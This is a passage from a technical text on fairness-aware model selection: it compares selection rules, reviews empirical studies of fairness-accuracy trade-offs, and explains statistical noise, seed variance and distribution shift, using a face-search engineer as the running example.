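Han and colleagues compared four debiasing methods on a task where a model predicts which of 28 professions a person has from a short online biography. The groups combine sex with whether the person comes from a wealthy country. One method is iterative null-space projection (INLP). The other three are adversarial. ADV uses one adversary, DADV uses several, and A-ADV also gives its adversary the person's true profession. The researchers used each of seven rules to pick a setting from the validation data. The table gives the test DTO of each pick in percentage points, where smaller is better.

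| Selection rule | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 | A-ADV |
| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 | INLP |
| Highest accuracy, fairness at least 5 points above plain training | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 | A-ADV |
| Highest accuracy, fairness at least 10 points above plain training | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.0 | A-ADV |
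| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 | DADV |
| Highest fairness, accuracy at most 5 points below plain training | 41.9 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 43.8 | DADV |
| Highest fairness, accuracy at most 10 points below plain training | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 | ADV |

Each of the four methods comes first under at least one selection rule, so a researcher could present any of them as the best by choosing the rule.

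Selecting on fairness alone lowers accuracy the most. A-ADV's accuracy is 69.7% when the setting is selected by DTO and 37.9% when it is selected by fairness. The INLP model with the highest fairness scores perfectly on fairness in the test set, but its accuracy is 29.8%. A model that labelled everyone a professor would do about as well, because professors make up 29.9% of the training data.

The comparison favors DTO, because DTO is both one of the selection rules and the measure used to judge them. The study is also better evidence that method rankings are unstable than that any one method is best. A-ADV leads DADV by one point when settings are selected by DTO, but the accuracy and fairness of both methods at their selected settings varied by about five to eight points between runs.

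The disagreement also appears when the candidates are ready-made models. In February 2026, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* tested twelve vision-language models, which answer questions about images, without training them further. On average over five datasets, the three scores favour three different models:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Gap | Worst-group accuracy |
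|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 78.7% | 5.1 | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 78.4% | 3.4 | 76.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.5% | 2.1 | 72.6% |

The first two are nearly tied on overall and worst-group accuracy. Gemma has the smallest subgroup gap of all twelve, but its worst-group accuracy is almost four points lower than that of either of the first two.

### Comparing whole frontiers

To compare methods without picking a setting, Han and colleagues plot the best fairness each method achieves at each level of accuracy and calculate the area under this frontier. This is equivalent to adding up the DTO in every direction from the ideal point, where a smaller total means a larger area. DADV scores 44.5, A-ADV 44.0, ADV 43.6 and INLP 39.8. The score is useful here because the curves for DADV and A-ADV cross, so a reader cannot rank the two methods by looking at them.

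The area under the accuracy-fairness frontier describes a method's whole range of settings, while an engineer deploys only one. Suppose method A has one good setting, with accuracy 0.88 and fairness 0.88. Method B has two, one with accuracy 0.90 and fairness 0.80, and the other with accuracy 0.70 and fairness 0.98. If the frontier is drawn as steps, the area is 0.774 for A and 0.846 for B. But an engineer who needs accuracy of at least 0.85 gets fairness of 0.88 from A and only 0.80 from B.

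Han and colleagues also propose a partial version, which counts only the part of the curve that meets a minimum accuracy or fairness. This removes settings that nobody would use, but it doesn't always fix the problem. Above an accuracy of 0.85, B's area is larger than A's (0.040 versus 0.026) because B's curve extends further to the right. The area can help an engineer decide which method to tune first, but the engineer still needs a rule for choosing the setting.

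### How much the worst-served group gains

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) report the largest effects in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They trained seven methods on four public datasets of images and text, trying 50 random combinations of hyperparameter values for each method on each dataset. They then chose the combination and stopping time with the highest validation accuracy, measured either on the worst group or on average. The test results below are averages over the four datasets, and the last column is calculated from the drops they report.

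| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, selected by worst group | Worst-group accuracy, selected by average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Group DRO is the best method when settings are chosen by worst-group accuracy. When they are chosen by average accuracy, it falls behind subsampling and almost eight points behind plain training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. An engineer with these datasets would gain more by switching from average to worst-group accuracy when choosing settings than by replacing plain training with group DRO.

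Stopping time accounts for part of this. The worst group's accuracy often peaks early and then declines, especially with reweighting and group DRO. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the best runs stopped after about 6 of 360 epochs with group DRO and about 3 with reweighting, but about 175 with subsampling.

Idrissi and colleagues also repeated the selection using only runs with weak regularisation and no early stopping. Worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting, 10.3 for group DRO and 9.4 for plain training, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. Fixing the number of epochs in advance is therefore fairly safe with subsampling and risky with the other methods.

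In medical imaging, Zong and colleagues also found that a better selection rule helps even without a fairness method. They tuned standard training on ten image datasets and compared three rules: highest overall AUC, minimax Pareto selection, and DTO with each group's best AUC as the ideal. On worst-group AUC, minimax Pareto selection had an average rank of about 1.5 out of 3, compared with about 2.5 for selection by overall AUC, a statistically significant difference. It was not significantly worse on overall AUC.

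That is encouraging, but ranks don't show how much the worst group gained. A rule gets the same rank whether it wins by 0.001 or 0.1. The test could also miss a real loss of overall AUC. If it used all 20 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, two rules' average ranks would have to differ by about 0.74 for the difference to be significant.

In the 2026 benchmark, the differences between choosing a model by overall performance and choosing it with a group-aware rule are small. The comparison covers three training methods on seven image datasets. For plain training, the group-aware rule is DTO on the groups' scores. For the other two methods, it is the benchmark's fairness-without-harm procedure, which looks first for models that serve both groups better than the plain baseline. The table shows the average change, in points, from switching to the group-aware rule, calculated from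 the published scores.

| Training method | Overall score | Gap | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −0.05 | −0.33 | +0.18 |
| Random image augmentation | −0.31 | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| Group DRO | −0.47 | −0.54 | −0.16 |

The gap narrows in all three rows, but the worst-served group gains only in the first row. With group DRO, the second rule lowered the worst-group score on five of the seven datasets. One likely reason is that the procedure can choose the smallest gap among models that make the better-served group worse off. Another is that a model's advantage on validation data often shrinks on test data.

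These changes are far smaller than the 10 to 24 points that Idrissi and colleagues found across their seven methods, and the definition of a group probably explains much of the difference. Idrissi and colleagues define a group by both class and attribute. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, one of the four groups is blond men. Only 2% of the men in the training data are blond, so a model that never predicted blond hair for a man would be about 98% accurate on men as a single group. Its worst-group accuracy would be zero if groups also depended on hair colour, because it would be wrong about every blond man.

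The 2026 benchmark and the medical study group people by the sensitive attribute alone, so a rare class has much less influence on their worst-group scores. Face search groups people the same way, so their smaller figures are probably the better guide for the engineer, although neither study tested retrieval.

### Choosing without group labels

Group labels are expensive to collect and sometimes unlawful or impossible to obtain. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that these labels matter more for selecting a model than for training one, so an engineer who can afford to label only some of the images should start with the validation set.

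Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, found that class labels can often do the job. Their study covers 20 algorithms, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models. In one part, they used six datasets and asked when to stop training if nobody knows the groups. They compared each stopping rule with an oracle that knows the groups and picks the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy:

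| Stopping rule | Average loss of worst-group accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 |
| Highest class-balanced accuracy | 2.7 |
| Smallest difference in accuracy between classes | 2.7 |
| Highest F1 score on the worst class | 5.1 |
| Highest overall AUROC | 8.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 |

The worst-class rule works well when the worst-served group belongs to a rare class, because a model that performs poorly on that class also performs poorly on the group. On the CheXpert X-rays, where the classes are imbalanced, choosing by overall accuracy lost 30.9 points and choosing by worst-class accuracy lost 0.4. On MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the classes are not noticeably imbalanced, the losses were 1.9 and 1.5 points.

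The worst-class rule is weaker when the neglected group is a small part of its class. Women make up 94% of the blond people in CelebA's training data, so a model can recognise blond hair well on average and still fail on blond men. The rule lost 5.0 points on CelebA, its worst result on the six datasets.

It doesn't transfer directly to face search either. Each person is a class, and many people in LFW have only one or two photographs, so the worst person's Recall@1 would be zero for every setting. Averaging Recall@1 over the lowest-scoring tenth of people with at least two photographs might work better. Even then, the engineer would need group labels for a test sample to find out whether the chosen model performs badly for one group.

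### When one fairness score hides another problem

A high worst-group score can come with many false alarms. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision on several datasets. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients are ill, and treat the ill and the healthy as two groups:

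| Model | Ill patients found | Healthy patients cleared | Worst-group accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 98% | 60% | 61% |
| Sensitive | 85% | 90% | 85% | 31% |

An engineer using the worst-group score would choose the sensitive model, which finds 125 more ill patients but also sends 760 more healthy people for further tests. That may be a good trade-off if the next test is a quick scan and a bad one if it is surgery, but the worst-group score doesn't account for this difference.

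Fairness measures also conflict with each other. The 2026 benchmark tested MCDP, a method that penalises differences between the groups' predictions, on recognising wavy hair in CelebA, with men and women as the groups. The score for demographic parity, where 100 means equal shares of positive predictions, rose from 67.2 to 93.1. However, overall accuracy fell from 86.6% to 80.3%, worst-group accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.1%, and the accuracy gap widened from 6.8 to 7.5 points. A selection rule based on demographic parity would strongly favour this change, even though the other three measures worsened.

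In *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues propose ManyFairHPO, a framework that searches for settings that do well on several fairness measures at once and shows users where the measures conflict. Users consider what harm each conflict could cause, then assign a weight to each measure. The framework combines the weights into a single score and selects one model.

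A lender that equalises approval rates by making loans people cannot repay could create a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the defaults would then seem to justify refusing that group later. Showing the conflict between measures before anyone sets the weights is an advantage. But as in any weighted sum, the weights depend on the units of each measure, and someone has to decide whose preferences the weights represent.

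People who see the group scores may also choose differently from any rule. Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, discuss a survey by Srivastava, Heidari and Krause in which participants chose the fairest of three invented models for predicting skin cancer:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
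| First | 94% | 89% | 99% | 10 |
| Second | 91% | 90% | 92% | 2 |
| Third | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0 |

The first model has the highest overall accuracy, the second has the highest worst-group accuracy and the third has the smallest gap. Most participants chose the first. In the formula $O - \mu\,G$, where $O$ is overall accuracy and $G$ is the gap, $\mu$ is the number of points of accuracy a person would give up to narrow the gap by one point. Choosing the first model implies a $\mu$ below 0.375.

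Forde and colleagues object that accuracy doesn't separate missed cancers from false alarms. If the disease were breast cancer, which is far more common in women, the second model's extra point of accuracy for women might mean fewer missed cases. It might instead mean only fewer false alarms, which would weaken the argument for the second model, and the participants had no way to know which it was.

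In one experiment, researchers trained 50 chest X-ray models that differed only in the random seed. For any one condition, overall AUC varied by at most 0.023, but the difference between men's and women's detection rates varied by as much as 0.226. Two models with similar overall AUC can therefore have quite different gaps between men and women.

Some types of model are less sensitive to the choice of selection metric. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 types of model on eight tabular datasets, such as census and credit data, with more than 340,000 configurations in total. Worst-group accuracy stayed high for tree-based models whichever metric was used for selection. Methods designed for fairness or robustness often did well on one metric and badly on another.

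One of the metrics they studied, CVaR risk, shows how this can happen. It measures the average loss on the worst-predicted fraction of cases, say the worst tenth. Suppose one model gives every case a probability of 0.5, so its log loss is always 0.69. Another makes every prediction with 95% confidence and is right on 90% of cases, so its average loss on the worst tenth is about 3.0. Selecting by CVaR would favour the first model, although it is no better than tossing a coin.

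### Evidence that fairness can cost little

So far, fairer models have usually been less accurate, but several studies found little or no conflict between fairness and accuracy. Gardner and colleagues found that XGBoost, a common tree-based method with no fairness term, had significantly better overall and worst-group accuracy than group DRO and a related robust method on three of their four largest datasets. A fair or robust method had higher worst-group accuracy than the best tree model on only two of the eight datasets. An engineer working with tabular data should probably start with tree models. That advice doesn't apply to face search, which needs a network that produces embeddings.

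Well-tuned plain training is also hard to beat on images. Zong and colleagues compared eleven algorithms, all with minimax Pareto selection, and none was significantly better than plain training on overall AUC, worst-group AUC or the gap. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps and doesn't use group labels, ranked highest on overall and worst-group AUC. It improved results for every group but sometimes widened the gap, so an engineer choosing by the gap could reject it.

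The 2026 benchmark broadly confirms this result with newer methods and with photographs of faces as well as medical images. Its most promising method was RandAugment, which makes random changes to the training images, such as rotations or colour changes. The benchmark reports that RandAugment improved both fairness and accuracy, but whether fairness improved depends on the score used. Compared with plain training, overall performance rose on all seven datasets, and the worst-group score rose on six and stayed the same on the seventh. However, the accuracy or AUC gap widened on five because the better-served group gained more than the other, so the results on those five look worse only when fairness is measured by the gap.

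Some apparent improvements disappeared on new data. DFR, which retrains a network's final layer, performed better than plain training for both groups on the validation sets of all seven datasets, but on the test sets of only two. RandAugment performed better for both groups on the validation and test sets of all seven.

The strongest claim that fairness requires little loss of accuracy comes from public policy. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2021), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. Each programme could help only a limited number of people, and a model ranked who should come first. They adjusted the model's output after training so that the programme would reach similar shares of the people in need in each group. Fairness improved substantially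 in every setting, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

An invented example shows why the loss can be so small. A programme has 1,000 places. Group M has 1,000 people in need and group N has 500. The model gives 800 places to M and 200 to N, and 60% of the places in each group go to people in need. The programme then moves 150 places from M to N. Near the cutoff, 50% of the people from M who lose a place are in need, compared with 46% of the people from N who gain one:

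| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Places that go to people in need | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| Share of M's people in need who get a place | 48.0% | 40.5% |
| Share of N's people in need who get a place | 24.0% | 37.8% |

The gap falls from 24 points to less than 3, and the programme reaches only six fewer people in need. The loss is small because the people who swap places have similar chances of being in need. But 75 people in need from M lose their places, so the groups' interests conflict as much as before, even though overall accuracy and fairness now barely conflict.

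### Why the studies disagree

The policy studies changed who gets a place after the model had ranked everyone. The four methods that Han and colleagues compared try to remove group information from the model's representation, and they can also remove information that the task needs. Moving a cutoff doesn't change the ranking within each group. It is also easy to reverse, whereas undoing a training penalty requires training another model. Face search has no places to reallocate, because finding the right photograph for one person doesn't prevent the system from finding the right one for someone else.

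How much fairness reduces accuracy also depends on the fairness measure. Requiring the same share of positive predictions in each group forces errors when one group has a higher rate of positive cases, as in the Adult income data. Requiring a model to reach the same share of the people in need in each group doesn't force errors if there are enough places, since a perfect model would reach all of them. Two studies of the same records can therefore reach different conclusions because they use different measures.

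A badly tuned plain-training baseline can also hide a trade-off, because a fairness method can easily beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Once the baseline is close to the frontier, further gains for one group are more likely to come at another group's expense. The 2026 benchmark compared how optimiser, batch size and network size affect plain training. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, caused the most variation in 23 of 35 combinations of dataset and score. A study that uses the same optimiser for every method may therefore be measuring which method happens to suit that optimiser.

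Performance is easier to improve on some datasets than on others. On Waterbirds, models go wrong mainly by relying on the background, and many methods reduce this reliance without lowering overall accuracy. OxonFair, one of the methods in the benchmark, raised overall accuracy there from 85.6% to 90.3% and worst-group accuracy from 84.2% to 89.5%. It slightly lowered both on CelebA. The benchmark paper therefore advises caution about using Waterbirds to judge fairness methods, since differences between social groups tend to be subtler and more persistent. Two of the studies that found large effects, by Idrissi and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, include Waterbirds.

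These findings give the engineer with thirty face-search models another reason to tune plain training as thoroughly as the fairness method and to apply the same selection rule to both. If the tuned plain model performs as well as the fairness method for the worst-served group, the engineer can avoid the trade-off.

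## Checking that the choice is not noise and will hold in use

A selection rule always returns a setting, even if that setting leads on the validation images mostly by luck. Even a setting that really is best on those images may do worse on the images people submit later. Both problems affect the worst-group score and the gap more than the overall score.

### How noisy each score is

If $q$ is the share of $n$ independent queries that succeed, its standard error is

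$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

Suppose the engineer tests setting 2 from the four-setting example on 2,000 validation queries. The table compares a set that matches the population with one split equally between M and N. In both cases, M has a 90% weight in the overall score.

| Score for setting 2 | Value | Standard error, 1,800 from M and 200 from N | Standard error, 1,000 from each |
|---|---|---|---|
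| Overall score | 0.888 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Group M | 0.90 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Group N (worst-group score) | 0.78 | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| Gap | 0.12 | 0.030 | 0.016 |

With 200 queries from N, the worst-group score is about four times as noisy as the overall score. The gap is slightly noisier still, because it includes the errors of both groups. Drawing equal numbers from each group roughly halves the noise in both fairness scores and barely affects the overall score. An engineer who can choose which images to label should label more from the rare group but keep the gallery as it will be in use.

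Setting 3 scores 0.80 for N, which is 0.02 above setting 2. With 200 queries, that difference is smaller than one standard error, so it doesn't show that setting 3 is better for N. If the engineer tested the settings on two independent samples, each sample would need about 6,500 queries from N to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

Testing both settings on the same queries takes far fewer queries, because on most of them both settings succeed or both fail, and those results cancel out. Suppose both settings succeed on 75% of N's queries, only setting 3 succeeds on 5%, only setting 2 on 3%, and neither on 17%. The standard error of the difference is then $\sqrt{(0.08 - 0.02^2)/n}$, and about 1,560 queries are enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons for language models because they reduce noise without requiring more queries.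 But 200 queries are too few. Setting 3 alone would succeed on ten of them and setting 2 alone on six, and a fair coin tossed 16 times gives a split at least that uneven 45% of the time.

These formulas assume independent queries, but two photographs of the same person are not independent. Miller found that accounting for such dependence tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage. Suppose N's 200 queries show 40 people five times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same person. They then provide as much information as about 67 independent queries, and the standard error rises from 0.029 to 0.051.

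The engineer can allow for this with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement and recalculates the score each time. Each draw should select people and include all their photographs. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) does this for face verification with 2,000 resamples and recalculates the acceptance threshold in each one, since the threshold is itself an estimate.

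### Why the worst group looks too bad

The lowest of several noisy scores is usually low partly by chance, and the highest is usually high partly by chance. Suppose a model has a true score of 0.80 for every group. On average, the engineer will see approximately these results:

| Groups | Queries per group | Worst-group score | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
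| 12 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

With twelve groups of 50 queries, a perfectly equal model appears to have a gap of 0.18.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the common measures of differences between groups all overstate them. For the variance of the group scores, they calculate by how much. If $\sigma_g$ is the standard error of group $g$'s score and there are $K$ groups, then

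$$\text{expected observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_g \sigma_g^2.$$

Subtracting the noise term from the measured variance between groups removes the bias. In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 0.8, but noise alone produces a variance of 0.0032, or an apparent standard deviation of 0.057 between groups.

An ordinary bootstrap doesn't correct this, because resampling adds noise to scores that are already noisy. In the simulations, 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance never contained the true value when the groups were equal, and contained it only 10% to 15% of the time when they differed. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the noise term from each bootstrap result, which raises coverage to between 93% and 99.7%. In the Adult income data, where the smallest age group makes up 0.1% of the test cases, the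 uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in true positive rates by age and race, but the corrected intervals included zero.

The bias doesn't cancel when the engineer compares settings, because it is largest when the groups' true scores are closest. Suppose one setting has true scores of 0.90 and 0.79 for two groups, and another has 0.80 for both. With 200 queries per group, the first setting's measured worst-group score averages 0.79. The second's averages only 0.784, because whichever group happens to score lower counts as the worst. The second setting is better for the worst-served group, but its measured worst-group score is the lower of the two more often than not. Comparing the settings on one group, fixed in advance, avoids this bias.

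### Why the winner looks too good

The highest score among thirty settings is usually partly due to chance. Suppose all thirty have a true score of 0.78 for N and any two disagree on 8% of queries. On 200 queries, the highest of the thirty scores will average about 0.81.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured this effect for prompts, the instructions given to a language model. They compared 36 alternatives with a starting prompt on detecting toxic comments. The best one raised the worst-group score by 1.9 percentage points, but the best of 36 would gain 2.7 points on average by chance alone. On a second task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the best gain was 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected by chance, so this gain was probably real.

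An engineer can calculate the same chance baseline from stored results, without training anything:

1. Resample the validation cases, using the same cases for every setting.
2. Calculate each setting's gain over plain training in that resample, and subtract the gain it had on the original data. The gains now vary around zero, as they would if no setting were better than plain training.
3. Record the largest of these gains, repeat a few thousand times, and take the average.

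If the winner's gain is no larger than this average, the sweep has found no evidence of an improvement.

The worst-group score can also understate a real gain. In a test on six languages, one prompt raised the score for Amharic, originally the worst-served language, by 6.1 points. German then had the lowest score, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Marchenko and Somov advise also reporting the gain for the originally worst group.

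Splitting a fixed validation set into more groups also makes it harder to tell settings apart. Dividing the sentence-pair examples into ten random groups reduced the number of significant gains from 17 to none, although the prompts and answers were the same.

### Training again with another seed

Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the images. A number called the random seed determines these choices. Changing the seed can change fairness more than changing a hyperparameter does.

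In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recognition model with six random seeds. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the word error rate varied by 4.68 points between seeds, while the usual bootstrap interval for a single run was only 1.76 points wide. They also varied how strongly the model compresses audio. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups and compression for 8.3%, although compression mattered far more for the gaps by age and gender.

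More test data doesn't reduce the variation between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged a test set of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the bootstrap interval became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed. More varied training data helped. With 460 hours of audio, the seed had a larger effect than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons, and with 960 hours of more diverse audio it did so in six.

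Average performance on familiar data does not show how much runs will differ on new data. On recordings similar to the training data, the six runs differed by 0.04 points in word error rate. On a different collection they differed by 8.57 points, and the seed that was best on the familiar recordings was worst on the new ones.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced most of the variation in fairness to the order of the training data. They trained 50 models for each condition. Changing only the order produced about as much variation as changing all sources of randomness, while changing only the initial weights produced little. Predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable, and the last few batches of training strongly influenced fairness.

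Fairness fluctuates between epochs of a single training run, even after overall performance has levelled off. Ganesh and colleagues propose using these fluctuations as a substitute for many runs, to save compute. They mostly tested a small network with one hidden layer, so an engineer with a large image network should first check the substitute against a few runs with different seeds.

A good enough test of the network that will be deployed shows how it performs, regardless of what other seeds would have produced. But one training run per setting is not enough if the engineer wants to attribute the improvement to $\lambda$, or expects to retrain the model every few months with the same hyperparameters.

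### Making the final choice

The engineer can shortlist about five settings and train each with four new seeds, which takes 20 more training runs instead of the 120 needed to run every setting with five seeds. The engineer then averages each setting's scores over its five seeds. If the worst-group score has a standard deviation of 0.02 between seeds, the difference between two of these averages still has a standard error of about 0.013 from the seeds alone.

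Next, the engineer resamples people and calculates the difference in scores between the shortlisted settings within each resample. The middle 95% of these differences gives an interval. Thirty settings form 435 pairs, so some intervals will exclude zero by chance. *evalci* (2026) describes software that corrects for this across every pair, including those the user might not have planned to report. Comparing each setting only with the leader leaves 29 comparisons, or four for a shortlist of five.

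Very small groups need separate treatment, because a few unlucky photographs can decide the worst-group score, as happened with the olive birds in the worked case. One option is to merge a small group with a similar one, if that makes sense for the application. Another is to average the scores of the worst few groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that when there were many groups, choosing models by the average of the three worst gave fairer results than using the single worst on all but one dataset. With only four groups, it made no significant difference.

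A third option is shrinkage, which moves each group's score $s_g$ towards the average $\bar{s}$, and moves it further when the score is noisier:

$$\hat{s}_g = w_g\,s_g + (1-w_g)\,\bar{s}, \qquad w_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_g^2}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the true variance between groups, estimated with the correction from Lum and colleagues. Suppose the average is 0.80, $\tau$ is 0.10, and a group scores 0.60. Its adjusted score is 0.69 with 30 queries and 0.605 with 1,000. Shrinkage makes a ranking steadier, but it can hide a real failure in a small group. The engineer should still publish the raw score and its interval, and collect more images of that group if the interval includes unacceptable values.

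Finally, the engineer applies the tie rule suggested earlier by choosing the tied setting with the highest overall score. A setting is tied with the leader if the paired interval for their difference includes zero and the difference is below a margin fixed before the comparison. If the difference exceeds the margin but the interval includes zero, the engineer needs more data.

In the four-setting example, setting 3 has the highest worst-group score. Setting 2 trails it by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.02, and counts as tied because the difference is within the 0.03 margin. Settings 1 and 4 trail by 0.10 and 0.07, which is outside the margin. The engineer chooses setting 2, which has an overall score of 0.888, compared with 0.854 for setting 3.

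When models are quick to train, the engineer can also estimate how often a setting would produce an unacceptably unfair model. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (Panero, Wit and Scutari, 2026) describes a nested bootstrap for this. It resamples the data and splits them into training and validation parts, then repeatedly resamples the training part, each time fitting a new model and measuring its fairness and accuracy on the validation part. Panero, Wit and Scutari suggest ranking settings by a loss that penalises falling short of the required fairness more than exceeding it. With 50 outer and 20 inner resamples, each setting requires fitting 1,000 models, which is practical for a regression but not for a deep network.

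### A test set used only once

Every comparison so far has used validation data, so the chosen setting still needs a score from the untouched test data.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, build this separation into training. Their method, FRG, limits how much any classifier trained on the embeddings can differ between groups in its share of positive predictions. The user sets the largest acceptable difference, $\varepsilon$, and the acceptable probability of failure, $\delta$. The method then works as follows:

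1. It divides the training data into a large part for finding a candidate and a small part for testing it. In the experiments, the split was 90% to 10%.
2. It uses the large part to train an embedding that should pass the test. Because it checks the same data many times during this search, it can widen its confidence bounds to allow for overfitting.
3. It trains an adversary on the embeddings of the large part.
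4. It runs the adversary on the small part and calculates an upper confidence bound on the difference between groups. If the bound is at most $\varepsilon$, it returns the embedding. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

It doesn't try a second candidate after a failure, because with enough attempts an unfair embedding would eventually pass by luck.

Luo and colleagues also kept separate validation and test sets for comparing methods. They trained each combination of hyperparameters at least three times, preferred combinations that met the limit on validation data, and broke ties by average AUC. Four competing methods met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. With $\delta = 0.1$, FRG stayed within the limit and found a solution, each in at least 90% of trials.

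The guarantee counts "No Solution Found" as a success, so the second figure is needed to interpret it. If a method returned an embedding in only 20% of trials, half of those embeddings could be unfair without exceeding a 10% limit on failures. The guarantee also assumes that the adversary is close to the best possible one and that future data resemble the test data.

For face search, the engineer should use the same procedure but not the same fairness measure, because face embeddings have to keep some group information. A suitable test might require 95% confidence that the chosen network's score for N is above 0.75. If the true score is 0.80, testing on about 400 independent queries from N gives the network an 80% chance of passing. If it fails, the engineer can choose another network but needs new test data to check it.

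### When the data change

Even a careful test describes only the kind of data it used. Suppose setting 2 goes to a site where 60% of the photographs are poorly lit, compared with 20% in the validation data. The invented scores below include those from the four-setting example:

| Setting and group | Good light | Poor light | Validation data | New site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 2, group M | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
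| Setting 2, group N | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Setting 3, group M | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Setting 3, group N | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The two settings tied for group N on the validation data, but setting 3 is better for N by 0.10 at the new site, where the overall scores are almost equal (0.838 and 0.830). The engineer could have noticed the difference for N by scoring well-lit and poorly lit validation queries separately. But only 40 of N's 200 queries were poorly lit, so the evidence would have been 27 successes against 20. An engineer who expects different cameras or lighting needs to collect images from those conditions before choosing.

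Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied 3,456 chest X-ray models trained on data from a Boston hospital. Models with better overall performance there also did better on X-rays from elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and sensitive attribute, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere ranged from 0.98 to −0.50. It was negative in five combinations, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

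They then compared eight ways to choose a model using only the original data. They kept models whose overall AUROC was within 5% of the best plainly trained model's, and checked the fairness of each choice in 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and attribute. Choosing the model whose embeddings contained the least information about the sensitive attribute led to a smaller average gap on the outside datasets than choosing the model with the smallest original gap. This is likely because a model can use group membership as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and the link between the two differs between hospitals.

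The evidence for this rule is weaker than its published p-value of about $10^{-93}$ suggests. A rank test on two sets of 42 results cannot give a value that small, so the calculation probably treated 1,000 bootstrap resamples as independent observations. The finding is still compatible with the proof by Jones and colleagues against removing group information, because that proof covers only training and test data from the same distribution. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) warns that removing demographic information can create new bias. For face search, an engineer could reasonably use this rule to break ties, but not as the main criterion.

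Comparing each group's score before and after a model is moved to a new site shows where a new gap comes from. The change in the gap equals the change in one group's score minus the change in the other's. When Yang and colleagues moved one model from Stanford's X-rays to Boston's, its rate of wrongly declaring patients healthy rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, creating a gap of 3.2 points where there had been almost none. Correcting only the gap would have left part of the problem, because the model had become worse for both groups.

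Sometimes the decision threshold causes the gap. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, compared 133 classifiers at two hospitals. False positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, but the models ranked images about equally well for each racial group. They suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining. This advice also applies to face verification, but not to a search that returns the nearest photograph without applying a threshold.

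### Monitoring and choosing again

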